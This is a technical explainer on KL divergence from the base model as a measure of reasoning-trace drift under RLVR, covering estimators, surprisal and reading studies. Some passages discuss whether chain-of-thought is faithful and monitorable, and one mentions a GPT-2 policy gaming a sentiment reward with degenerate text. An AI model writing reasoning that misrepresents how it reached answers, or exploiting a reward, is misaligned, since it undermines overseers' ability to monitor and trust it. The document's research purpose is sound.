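# KL divergence from the base model as a measure of drift in AI reasoning traces

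## What is reasoning-trace drift, and why measure it by distance from the base model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything written so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of its token probabilities:

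$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model thus defines a probability distribution over texts, so we can measure how far apart two such distributions are.

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text, so it learns to imitate documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how further training changes its output. When asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Further training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model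 learns to imitate given texts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model of a reinforcement learning run is the model before the run, which may be purely pretrained or instruction-tuned, meaning that SFT has already taught it to answer requests.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-5 thinking models with reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. For mathematics and code, the common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against test cases, and the outcome is the reward.

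### Why the reward leaves the wording free

Write $z$ for the trace and $a^*$ for the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward on a question is the probability of ending at $a^*$:

$$\pi(a^*\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$$

The trace counts only for how reliably it leads to the answer $a^*$, so a trace in plain English counts the same as one in fragments if both are equally reliable.

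Training still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning trace. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each question, compares each output's score with the group average, and applies the same upward or downward push to the probability of every token in that output. Odd phrasing can therefore spread because it helps the model or merely because it appeared in traces that scored above average.

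In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) modelled an RLVR training run as a series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, and proved that such a series can end arbitrarily far from human language. For SFT, where the training texts fix a target, they proved that a finite bound exists. The theorem shows what RLVR permits, but as they note, it does not show that RLVR causes drift or how much drift a practical run will produce.

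### What drifted traces look like

Reasoning-trace drift is the movement of a model's reasoning traces away from ordinary human language during reinforcement learning. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a purely pretrained model, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside designated tags. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

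DeepSeek attributed the language mixing to the base model's multilingual pretraining. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added SFT on thousands of conversational traces and an extra reward equal to the share of a trace's words in the target language. That reward made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. Language mixing may not be drift, though. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too.

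A stranger example comes from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. In the fragment that Sullivan and Koller reprint, the model's internal reasoning contains the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with stray quotation marks between them, followed directly by an announcement of the final code steps. Outsiders cannot measure how far this lies from GPT-5's base model, because that requires token probabilities from both models, which they do not have.

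GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, invented a shorthand while playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the model's notes. One of them, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is an ordered plan for changing two coloured mechanisms. Another, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, records the turn and the player's position, what they are carrying and which way they face. The model chose to carry these notes forward from one turn to the next, and the testers could read them. The testers could not see the model's hidden reasoning, so the notes are only indirect evidence about the trace itself.

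Any single number for drift has to cover all of these cases, though some are harder to understand than others. A bilingual reader loses little when a trace changes language halfway, and someone who can see the game board could probably learn Astra's notation in a few minutes. Study seems unlikely to reveal what "Ear illusions" means.

### KL divergence

The candidate number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Take a text that the trained model has written. At each token, compare the log-probability that the trained model gave it with the log-probability that the base model gives the same token in the same place. Add up the differences, and average the totals over many texts:

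$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy (the model in training) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model it is compared with. KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two models are identical.

Suppose the base model splits its next token evenly between "so" and "thus", and after training the policy chooses "so" nine times in ten. The KL at that position is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37 nats. This is reverse KL, the version in the formula, which averages over the trained policy's text. Forward KL averages over the base model's text and gives about 0.51 nats, so the order of the two models matters. Lambert notes that practitioners speak loosely of "KL distance", although the quantity lacks the formal properties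 of a distance. Any reported KL is an estimate from samples, because nobody can average over every possible trace.

KL is already at hand because many training runs use it as a penalty. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a difference in timing: the reward usually arrives at the end of the output, while the penalty is spread over the tokens, each of which costs $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. In a plain RLVR objective, then, the penalty is the one term that bears directly on how the trace is worded.

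The penalty can be weak. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001. With that setting and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a trace of 10,000 tokens would have to average 0.1 nats per token before the penalty in this formula cancelled the reward. The reference model also doesn't have to be the base model. DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so for most of the run the penalty was based on how far the model had moved since the last replacement, not since the start. Some current recipes drop the penalty altogether.

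### Where the penalty came from

The technique is older than reasoning models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from control theory and used it to improve a network that composed melodies. When the network was trained on data alone, its melodies wandered and repeated notes. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory, and penalised its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network so that it would keep what it had learned from real tunes. They applied the same method to strings that encode molecules.

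Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied KL control to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They split the penalty into two parts. One rewards words that the original model finds probable, which keeps the language realistic. The other rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, which guards against dialogue systems' known tendency to collapse into a few stock replies.

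*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) made the KL penalty part of the standard method for language models. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Human judges rated the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained against an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, the model wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They plotted reward against KL and found that letting the policy move further from the starting model increased reward "at the cost of less natural samples".

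That remark is the earliest support for using KL to measure readability, but it is weak. The plot does not show naturalness. The continuations were 24 tokens long, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens and later twice that. In the experiments with human judges, the researchers held KL to 6 or 10 nats for the whole passage. Gibberish could also score well on the reward, which is much harder when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

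An accident in the same project showed that the penalty protects fluency. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. The model then wrote fluent text of the kind that the judges had been told to rate lowest.

There is a theoretical reason to expect more from the penalty than fluency. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their results:

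$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is 1 or 0, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so the odds between any two correct outputs stay the same as in the base model. If the base model is a thousand times more likely to produce a plainly worded correct solution than a garbled correct one, so is the ideal policy. Actual training may fall short of this ideal. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million continuations, though more training largely closed it.

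So the KL penalty has been used to keep text natural and varied, and to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward can be trusted. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says the penalty's motivation is "not widely understood" and stresses its role in preventing the distribution from collapsing. KL divergence has proved useful for these purposes, but it may still be a poor measure of whether someone can read the resulting text.

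### Three things a reader may want

The least demanding of these is ordinary wording, which means that the trace uses the words and constructions that people use. KL from a model of human text comes closest to measuring this, because such a model assigns low probability to unusual tokens.

A trace is legible if a reader can follow its steps, so whether it counts as legible depends on the reader and the test. Sullivan and Koller gave three small instruction-tuned models the opening part of a trace, without the question, and had them guess the trace's final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned base model as the reader. They measured how well the copy predicted each token of the trained model's trace and, separately,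 how often the two models still solved the problem when they took turns writing the steps. They warn that solving problems this way does not prove that the copy understands the trained model's steps, because the copy may be correcting errors or doing part of the reasoning on its own.

A reasoning trace can use ordinary words and still be hard to follow. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a small Llama model trained with RLVR on school arithmetic uses everyday words but confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Astra's notes use odd notation, but a reader can decode the plan in them.

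A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the output. This is separate from whether a reader can follow the trace, since a model could reach an answer one way and write out a clear derivation that reaches it another way. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, but METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) gives an encouraging result for harder problems. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it.

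### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that legibility falls as KL from the base model grows, and does so closely enough for KL to serve as a proxy for legibility. KL is appealing because it is easy to compute. It takes one extra pass of the base model over text the policy has already written, with no human readers or comprehension test, and a training run with a KL penalty against the base model computes it anyway.

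The claim uses the base model as a substitute for human language, and human language as a substitute for clear reasoning. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model, averaged over human text, and treat the human distribution as impossible to compute. Substituting the base model is reasonable if it is purely pretrained, because it was fitted to human writing. But as the rambling Llama sample illustrates, human writing as a whole is not a standard for clear reasoning. An instruction-tuned base model writes more helpfully, but it has already moved some way from the human distribution.

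The other substitution is to use KL as a measure of legibility. Sullivan and Koller did the reverse. They could not compute drift, so they measured legibility and inferred drift from it. Both inferences depend on the same link between drift and legibility, which Sullivan and Koller assumed but did not test.

A loose correlation between KL and legibility would not be enough to predict when traces will stop making sense to a reader. For that, a given KL would have to correspond to roughly the same legibility from one training run to the next. Even then, KL would not measure faithfulness, since a trace can stay close to the base model's language and be easy to follow without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

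## What does KL count, and which part of it could a reader notice?

KL from the base rises when the policy writes things that the base gives low probability, or when the policy becomes more certain about what to write. Someone reading a trace could notice only the first change, because they see what the policy wrote but not how many other things it might have written.

### Surprisal minus entropy

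The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 1/4 has 1.39 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 has 6.9 nats. Take the base model as the reference and separate the two logarithms in the formula for reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{base's surprisal at the policy's text}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{policy's entropy}}$$

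The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average surprisal of the policy's text under the base model. The second, the entropy, is the average surprisal of the same text under the policy itself. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and zero when it always writes the same one. Because KL is the first term minus the second, it goes up if the cross-entropy rises or the entropy falls while the other stays fixed.

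This identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma, let Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues split their chatbot penalty into two terms. An ordinary KL penalty weights the two terms equally. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave them separate weights to encourage more varied output without weakening the pull towards the reference model.

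When a model learns from human preferences under an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy exaggerates those preferences. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, and the reference model favours neither, then at $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives the popular answer 99.9999% of the time. The same happens with synonyms. If 55% of raters prefer one of two words, then at $\beta=0.01$, which is at the low end of the usual range for this kind of training, the odds in favour of that word are about 500 million to one. The policy then almost never uses the other word, which raises its KL even though hardly anyone cared about the choice.

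This exact mechanism does not apply to RLVR, which has no raters and uses a checker that gives every correct answer the same reward. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a growing body of research in which entropy still drops to a very low level during RLVR, so the second term can be large in these runs.

### Three choices of a word

Suppose that at a single token the base gives four equally good wordings a probability of 0.25 each, and that after training the policy always writes the same one. The policy's entropy is zero, so KL equals the surprisal of its text under the base, which is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The base's own samples have the same surprisal, since each wording has a probability of 0.25, so the policy's text is no less likely under the base than the base's own text. The earlier example of "so" and "thus" works the same way.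 The base gave both words a probability of 0.5, so all 0.37 nats came from the policy's greater certainty.

Suppose the base model gives one word probability 0.9 and another 0.1, and the policy always writes the likelier one. The KL divergence is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, which is also the average surprisal of the policy's text under the base model. The base model's own samples average 0.325 nats of surprisal, because one word in ten is the less likely one. The policy's text is therefore more predictable than the base model's, even though KL has risen from zero.

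In the third case, the base model gives probability 0.999 to the expected word and 0.001 to an odd one, and the policy always writes the odd one. The KL is 6.9 nats. The base model's own samples have an average surprisal of only 0.008 nats, so almost all of the KL comes from strangeness.

A word can be improbable without being strange. Where a story introduces a character, a base model might spread its probability evenly over a thousand names, giving each a probability of 0.001 and a surprisal of 6.9 nats. A policy that always chose the same name would score 6.9 nats of KL there without writing anything odd. Slocum and colleagues found a mild version of this in a chat model that they had trained on human preferences. Asked for stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same doctor's name. A reader would notice the repetition across a hundred stories, but couldn't detect it from one.

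What counts, then, is surprisal compared with the base's own average in the same place. Adding and subtracting the base's entropy, $H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, gives a more useful split:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\left[\text{surprisal}-H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]}_{\text{rise in surprisal}}+\underbrace{\left[H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)\right]}_{\text{loss of entropy}}$$

| What the policy does | Rise in surprisal | Loss of entropy | KL |
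|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes one of four equal wordings | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Always writes the word with base probability 0.9 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Always writes the word with base probability 0.001 | 6.90 | 0.01 | 6.91 |
| Writes odd words half the time instead of a tenth | 1.80 | −1.29 | 0.51 |

The last row shows that the two parts can also offset each other. The base gives a plain word a probability of 0.9 and ten odd words 0.01 each, while the policy gives the plain word 0.5 and the odd words 0.05 each. Odd words make up half of the policy's output, and surprisal rises by 1.80 nats. But the policy is also less certain than the base, which subtracts 1.29 nats, so KL is lower than in the first row, where nothing strange happened. Text can go wrong in this way in practice. When Slocum and colleagues flattened a model's token probabilities by sampling at a temperature of 1.4, its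 stories varied more but filled up with non-words.

Greater certainty in the policy can add at most the base's entropy to KL, because entropy cannot fall below zero. Any KL above that amount must come from a rise in surprisal. In the third row the base's entropy is 0.008 nats, and KL is far above it. In the first row KL equals the base's entropy, so we can't tell from KL alone whether the text became stranger. The same holds for averages over a whole trace, provided that the base's entropy is taken at the same positions in the policy's text. The base model pass that produces the log-probabilities for KL also produces these entropies, so the check takes very little extra compute.

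### From one token to a whole trace

A trace's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this to break the KL between two models into one term per position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

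This is the chain rule for KL. Each term compares the two models' distributions over the next token, as in the one-word cases, given the text the policy has generated so far. The possible next tokens include the end-of-text marker.

Each term in the sum averages the log-ratio over every token the policy might write next, and this average is never negative. The log-ratio of a single written token is negative when training made that token less likely than it was in the base model, as with "thus" in the "so" and "thus" example. There, the log-ratio is 0.59 nats for "so" and −1.61 nats for "thus".

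Each position adds zero or more to a trace's KL, so longer traces tend to have larger totals. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) states a lemma that if a constant fraction of the positions in a trace deviate from the reference by some minimum amount, the total grows at least in proportion to length. At 0.05 nats per token, a trace of 100 tokens has a KL of 5 nats and one of 10,000 tokens has 500. The longer trace takes more time to read, but its individual paragraphs need not be any harder. If training lengthens a model's traces, KL per trace can therefore rise steeply even if the wording doesn't change.

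Dividing by length removes that effect but can hide a few very odd tokens. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens contains ten tokens as odd as the one in the third case. Together they add 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per token. A slight, harmless gain in certainty that adds 0.05 nats at every position would raise the average seven times as much. If the ten odd tokens fall where the solution changes direction, a reader may be unable to follow it, even though the average barely changes.

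Total KL and KL per token are easy to confuse because both are in nats. Ziegler and colleagues' looser limit, 10 nats for 24 tokens, allowed an average of 0.42 nats per token. Over a trace of 10,000 tokens, the same 10 nats would allow only 0.001 per token, which is about 400 times stricter.

Even "KL per token" is ambiguous when traces differ in length. If one trace has 100 tokens and 10 nats, and another has 10,000 tokens and 100 nats, averaging the two traces' rates gives 0.055 nats per token, while dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.011. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly notes that its entropy measure, an average over tokens, differs from the entropy of the whole response. Subtracting a per-token entropy from a per-trace surprisal would give a meaningless result.

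Surprisal is also reported in other units. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so an average of 1.39 nats per token is a perplexity of 4, the same as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Studies of reading often use bits, and one nat is 1.443 bits.

### Which model's text to average over

Everything so far concerns reverse KL, which is averaged over the policy's text. Lambert distinguishes it from forward KL by what each penalises. Reverse KL is large when the policy often generates text that is unlikely under the reference, while forward KL is large when the policy stops generating text that is likely under the reference.

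In the earlier example of four equally likely wordings, suppose the policy keeps a probability of 0.001 for each of the three it has nearly abandoned. Reverse KL is then 1.36 nats and forward KL is 3.8. If the policy cuts each of those three probabilities to one in a million, a reader would still see the same familiar wording. Reverse KL rises only to 1.39, while forward KL reaches 9.0 and has no upper limit. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, makes the general point that the forward penalty goes to infinity as the policy's probability for something the target allows goes to zero, whereas reverse KL adds no penalty for an option the policy never takes.

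New oddities, by contrast, raise reverse KL more than forward KL. Suppose the policy starts to write a strange word 5% of the time, the base gives that word a probability of 0.001, and both put the remaining probability on a plain word. Reverse KL is then 0.15 nats and forward KL is 0.05. If the base gives the strange word a probability of one in a million instead, reverse KL rises to 0.49 and forward KL is still 0.05. Forward KL hardly depends on how strange the new word is, because the base almost never writes it.

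Reverse KL is therefore the better starting point for legibility, since people read the policy's text. Sullivan and Koller define drift in the forward direction, so reverse KL from the base model differs from their definition in direction as well as in using the base model as a stand-in for human language.

When KL is used as a training penalty, its direction also affects how varied the output stays. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, which are common conditions in RLVR, both directions tend to favour a policy that concentrates on a single high-reward region. This happens even though textbooks call only reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it lets a policy settle on one kind of output, and call forward KL "mass-covering". In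 a test on the small pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

Papers also use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses "forward KL" for the divergence of the policy from the reference, averaged over the policy's choices, but most of this literature calls that quantity "reverse KL". The formula is therefore a safer guide than the name to which divergence a paper reports.

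### Why surprisal might matter to a human reader

So far "strange" has meant improbable under the base model. The best theoretical reason to think people would notice such text comes from psycholinguistics, where researchers have long used surprisal to explain why some words take longer to read than others.

*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) models a reader who is partway through a sentence and assigns probabilities to several interpretations. The next word rules some of them out and multiplies the probability of each of the rest by the same factor, one divided by the word's probability. Levy measures the effort of this update by the KL divergence of the reader's beliefs after the word from those before it. This KL is the logarithm of the common factor, which is the word's surprisal. If four interpretations are equally likely and a word rules out all but one, the KL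 is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

This KL compares one reader's beliefs at two moments, so it differs from the KL between policy and base. The two are connected because the first term of the decomposition is the average surprisal of the policy's text under the base model. If the base model's expectations resemble a person's, that term estimates how much effort a person needs to read the text. Levy's argument does not connect the second term, the policy's entropy, to reading effort.

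The theory predicts that reading time rises with the logarithm of a word's improbability. *Prediction in reading*, a review of the field, explains that a fall in probability from 1 to 0.5 should therefore slow a reader as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.05. On the rival view, reading time depends on probability itself, and the second fall should have almost no effect. Which view is right matters for KL because KL also uses logarithms. If the rival view were right, a word with a probability of 0.0001 would be barely harder to read than one with a probability of 0.01, yet its surprisal would be 4.6 nats higher.

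The evidence favours a logarithmic relation between a word's predictability and its reading time. Smith and Levy (2013) reported this in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, and Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) tested it on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They fitted a statistical model that allowed almost any shape of curve, and the result was close to a straight line in surprisal. If reading time were linear in probability instead, the curve should have flattened at about 4 nats. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) had found support for the linear view using carefully controlled sentences, but Buggy and colleagues found a logarithmic effect when they tried to repeat that result with eye tracking in 2026, a replication listed in FORRT's catalogue under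 *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*.

A surprising word slows reading only modestly. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal added about 2.1% to reading time, and reading times for the least and most surprising words differed by about 118 milliseconds. The effect shrank when participants had to do a memory task as they read. Following a long derivation also takes memory, so surprising words may slow a reader less there than in a news story.

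Small differences in average surprisal over a whole text can accompany differences in reading ease that people can feel. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading *Guardian* articles, either in their original form or as simplified by language teachers. Surprisal tended to predict how much the simplification eased reading better than standard readability formulas or ratings by large language models did. It averaged 5.01 bits per word in the originals and 4.77 in the simplified versions, a difference of 0.24 bits, or 0.17 nats. Native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified text, and second-language readers 32 milliseconds less, though the simplified text also had shorter words, which will account for some of the time saved.

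Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, finds a similar scale using the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which scores a text by the US school grade that should be able to read it. With sentence length held fixed, one grade corresponds to 0.18 nats of surprisal per word. Ehara's surprisal is based only on how common each word is, not on its context, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but both suggest that a fraction of a nat per word is a real difference in difficulty.

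A policy can easily reach a KL of that size just by becoming more certain. Suppose that at every fourth word the base model gives equal probability to two synonyms, and the policy always uses the same one. This would add 0.17 nats of KL per word, as much as the gap in surprisal between the newspaper articles and their simplified versions, but the text would be no harder to read.

### The base model is an unusual reader

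All of this uses the base model's expectations as a stand-in for a person's, but the two seem to match less closely as models improve. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, each increase in model size made surprisal a worse predictor of human reading times. The larger models gave too little surprisal to nouns, adjectives and names, probably because they had learned facts and phrases from far more text than any person reads. Shain and colleagues likewise found that the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters.

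Training data seems to be the main cause. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of contemporary size predict reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, that the best predictors are models that behave like n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences.

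The base models in current RLVR runs have trained on far more than two billion tokens. Mathematical traces are full of technical terms and theorem names, and a large model's surprisal on such words is likely to be lower than a person's. A student could therefore read a trace slowly even though the base model assigns it high probability.

Unlike KL from the base model, surprisal can be computed without the base model. A small model's surprisal on the same trace can serve as an estimate of reading effort, which is one reason to report surprisal separately from KL. Jiao and colleagues' token-prediction test measured only the surprisal term, but still used the base model to compute it.

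### Slow reading and failed understanding

The reading studies support the prediction that if training raises the surprisal of a model's traces, people will probably read them more slowly. That doesn't mean people will also understand them less. Gruteke Klein and colleagues distinguish reading ease, which shows in eye movements, from comprehension ease, which researchers usually test by asking questions about the text. A text can have one without the other. A mathematician may read a dense proof slowly and understand all of it, while a reader could skim the small Llama model's trace about the dog easily, even though its reasoning is muddled.

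Reading times also don't show how much surprisal it takes before comprehension fails. The participants were reading stories, news and other coherent English, and some analyses leave out the people who got lost. Oh and Schuler, for example, discarded one dataset's readings from anyone who had answered three or fewer comprehension questions correctly. We can't use a straight line fitted to people who are following a story to predict where they would lose track of it, and a fragment like "Ear illusions" may lie well beyond that point.

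## How is KL estimated, and how far can the number be trusted?

KL is an average over every trace the policy could write, and there are far too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token texts. Amini and colleagues note that computing KL exactly is provably hard even for some language models much simpler than neural networks, so a better algorithm is unlikely to help. Researchers therefore estimate KL from sampled traces, and their estimates can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the formula and sampling method.

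### Three estimators

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio itself, which the sample code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds up over each sampled trace. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this estimator k1 and compares it with two others. Write $r$ for the probability that the reference gives to a sampled token, divided by the probability that the policy gives to it:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

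k1 is unbiased, which means that its average over many samples is the true KL. A single k1 value can be negative, as the log-ratio for "thus" was in the earlier example. k2 avoids negative values by squaring the log-ratio, but it is biased.

k3 is k1 plus the term $r-1$. When the tokens come from the policy, $r$ averages exactly 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 stays unbiased. The term is positive where k1 is negative, so it can cancel much of k1's noise. k3 is never negative, because $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

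Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the likelier token comes up | Value if the other comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

On a single token, k1's standard deviation is almost three times the quantity it estimates. In a trace of ten such tokens, the k1 total is negative about one time in eight. k3 has the same average as k1 and about a third of the spread. k2 has the least spread, but it is biased, and taking more samples does not remove the bias.

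Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions almost coincided and the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. When they were further apart and the true KL was 0.5, k2 overestimated it by 25%, and k3's standard deviation was only slightly lower than k1's. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. GRPO uses k3 for its KL penalty.

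k1's noise is less of a problem when measuring drift over long traces. Over 10,000 independent tokens like those in the example, the k1 total would be 1,927 nats with a standard deviation of 55, an error of about 3%. Differences between prompts will often matter more than this error.

### When the policy is nearly certain

k3's advantage depends on the two distributions being close, and RLVR often pulls them apart by making the policy more certain. Take the earlier case in which the base model gives four wordings a probability of 0.25 each, and the policy keeps only 0.001 for each of the three it has nearly abandoned. The true KL is 1.36 nats. When the policy writes its favourite wording, k3 is 0.63. When it writes one of the others, k3 is 243.

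These values average 1.36 only over a very large sample. In 100 such positions, there is a 74% chance that none of the abandoned wordings appears, in which case the k3 average is 0.63, less than half the true KL. If one appears, the k3 average rises to 3.1. The k1 average is 1.38 when none appears and 1.31 when one does. If the policy cuts the probability of each of the three abandoned wordings to one in a million, k3 will give about 0.64 in almost any sample of practical size, while the true KL is 1.39.

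Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ in their tails (the outputs that one of them almost never produces). So k3, which looks best for small changes, can badly understate the loss of entropy in a sharpened model. A KL curve logged with k3 during training may therefore be too low for long stretches, with occasional spikes.

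k1 also has an advantage for anyone who wants to separate strangeness from certainty, because its average splits into the cross-entropy and entropy terms. The extra term in k3 belongs to neither.

KL is sensitive to tiny probabilities, whichever estimator is used. If the policy always writes a word that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that position adds 13.8 nats. If the chance is one in a billion, it adds 20.7 nats. A reader would find the word equally odd in both cases, but the difference changes the average over a 100-token trace by 0.07 nats per token.

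### Summing over the vocabulary

k1's noise comes partly from which text the policy has written so far and partly from which token it draws next. The second part is avoidable. At each position, both models calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a program can average the log-ratio over all of them instead of using only the token drawn. Amini and colleagues do this at every position of a sampled trace and add up the results. In the two-token example, the average is 0.193 whichever token is drawn.

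This is a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, named after a statistical theorem about reducing variance by averaging out part of the randomness. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. The remaining variance comes from differences between traces, since each trace gives the models different text as context.

To measure the gain, Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones. They sampled 4,000 continuations from the resulting model for each of 512 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long, and estimated its KL from the film-review model as 6.76. With one continuation per opening, the standard deviation of the overall estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the new estimator. The new estimator therefore has about half the variance, which is roughly the reduction k1 would get from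 doubling the number of samples.

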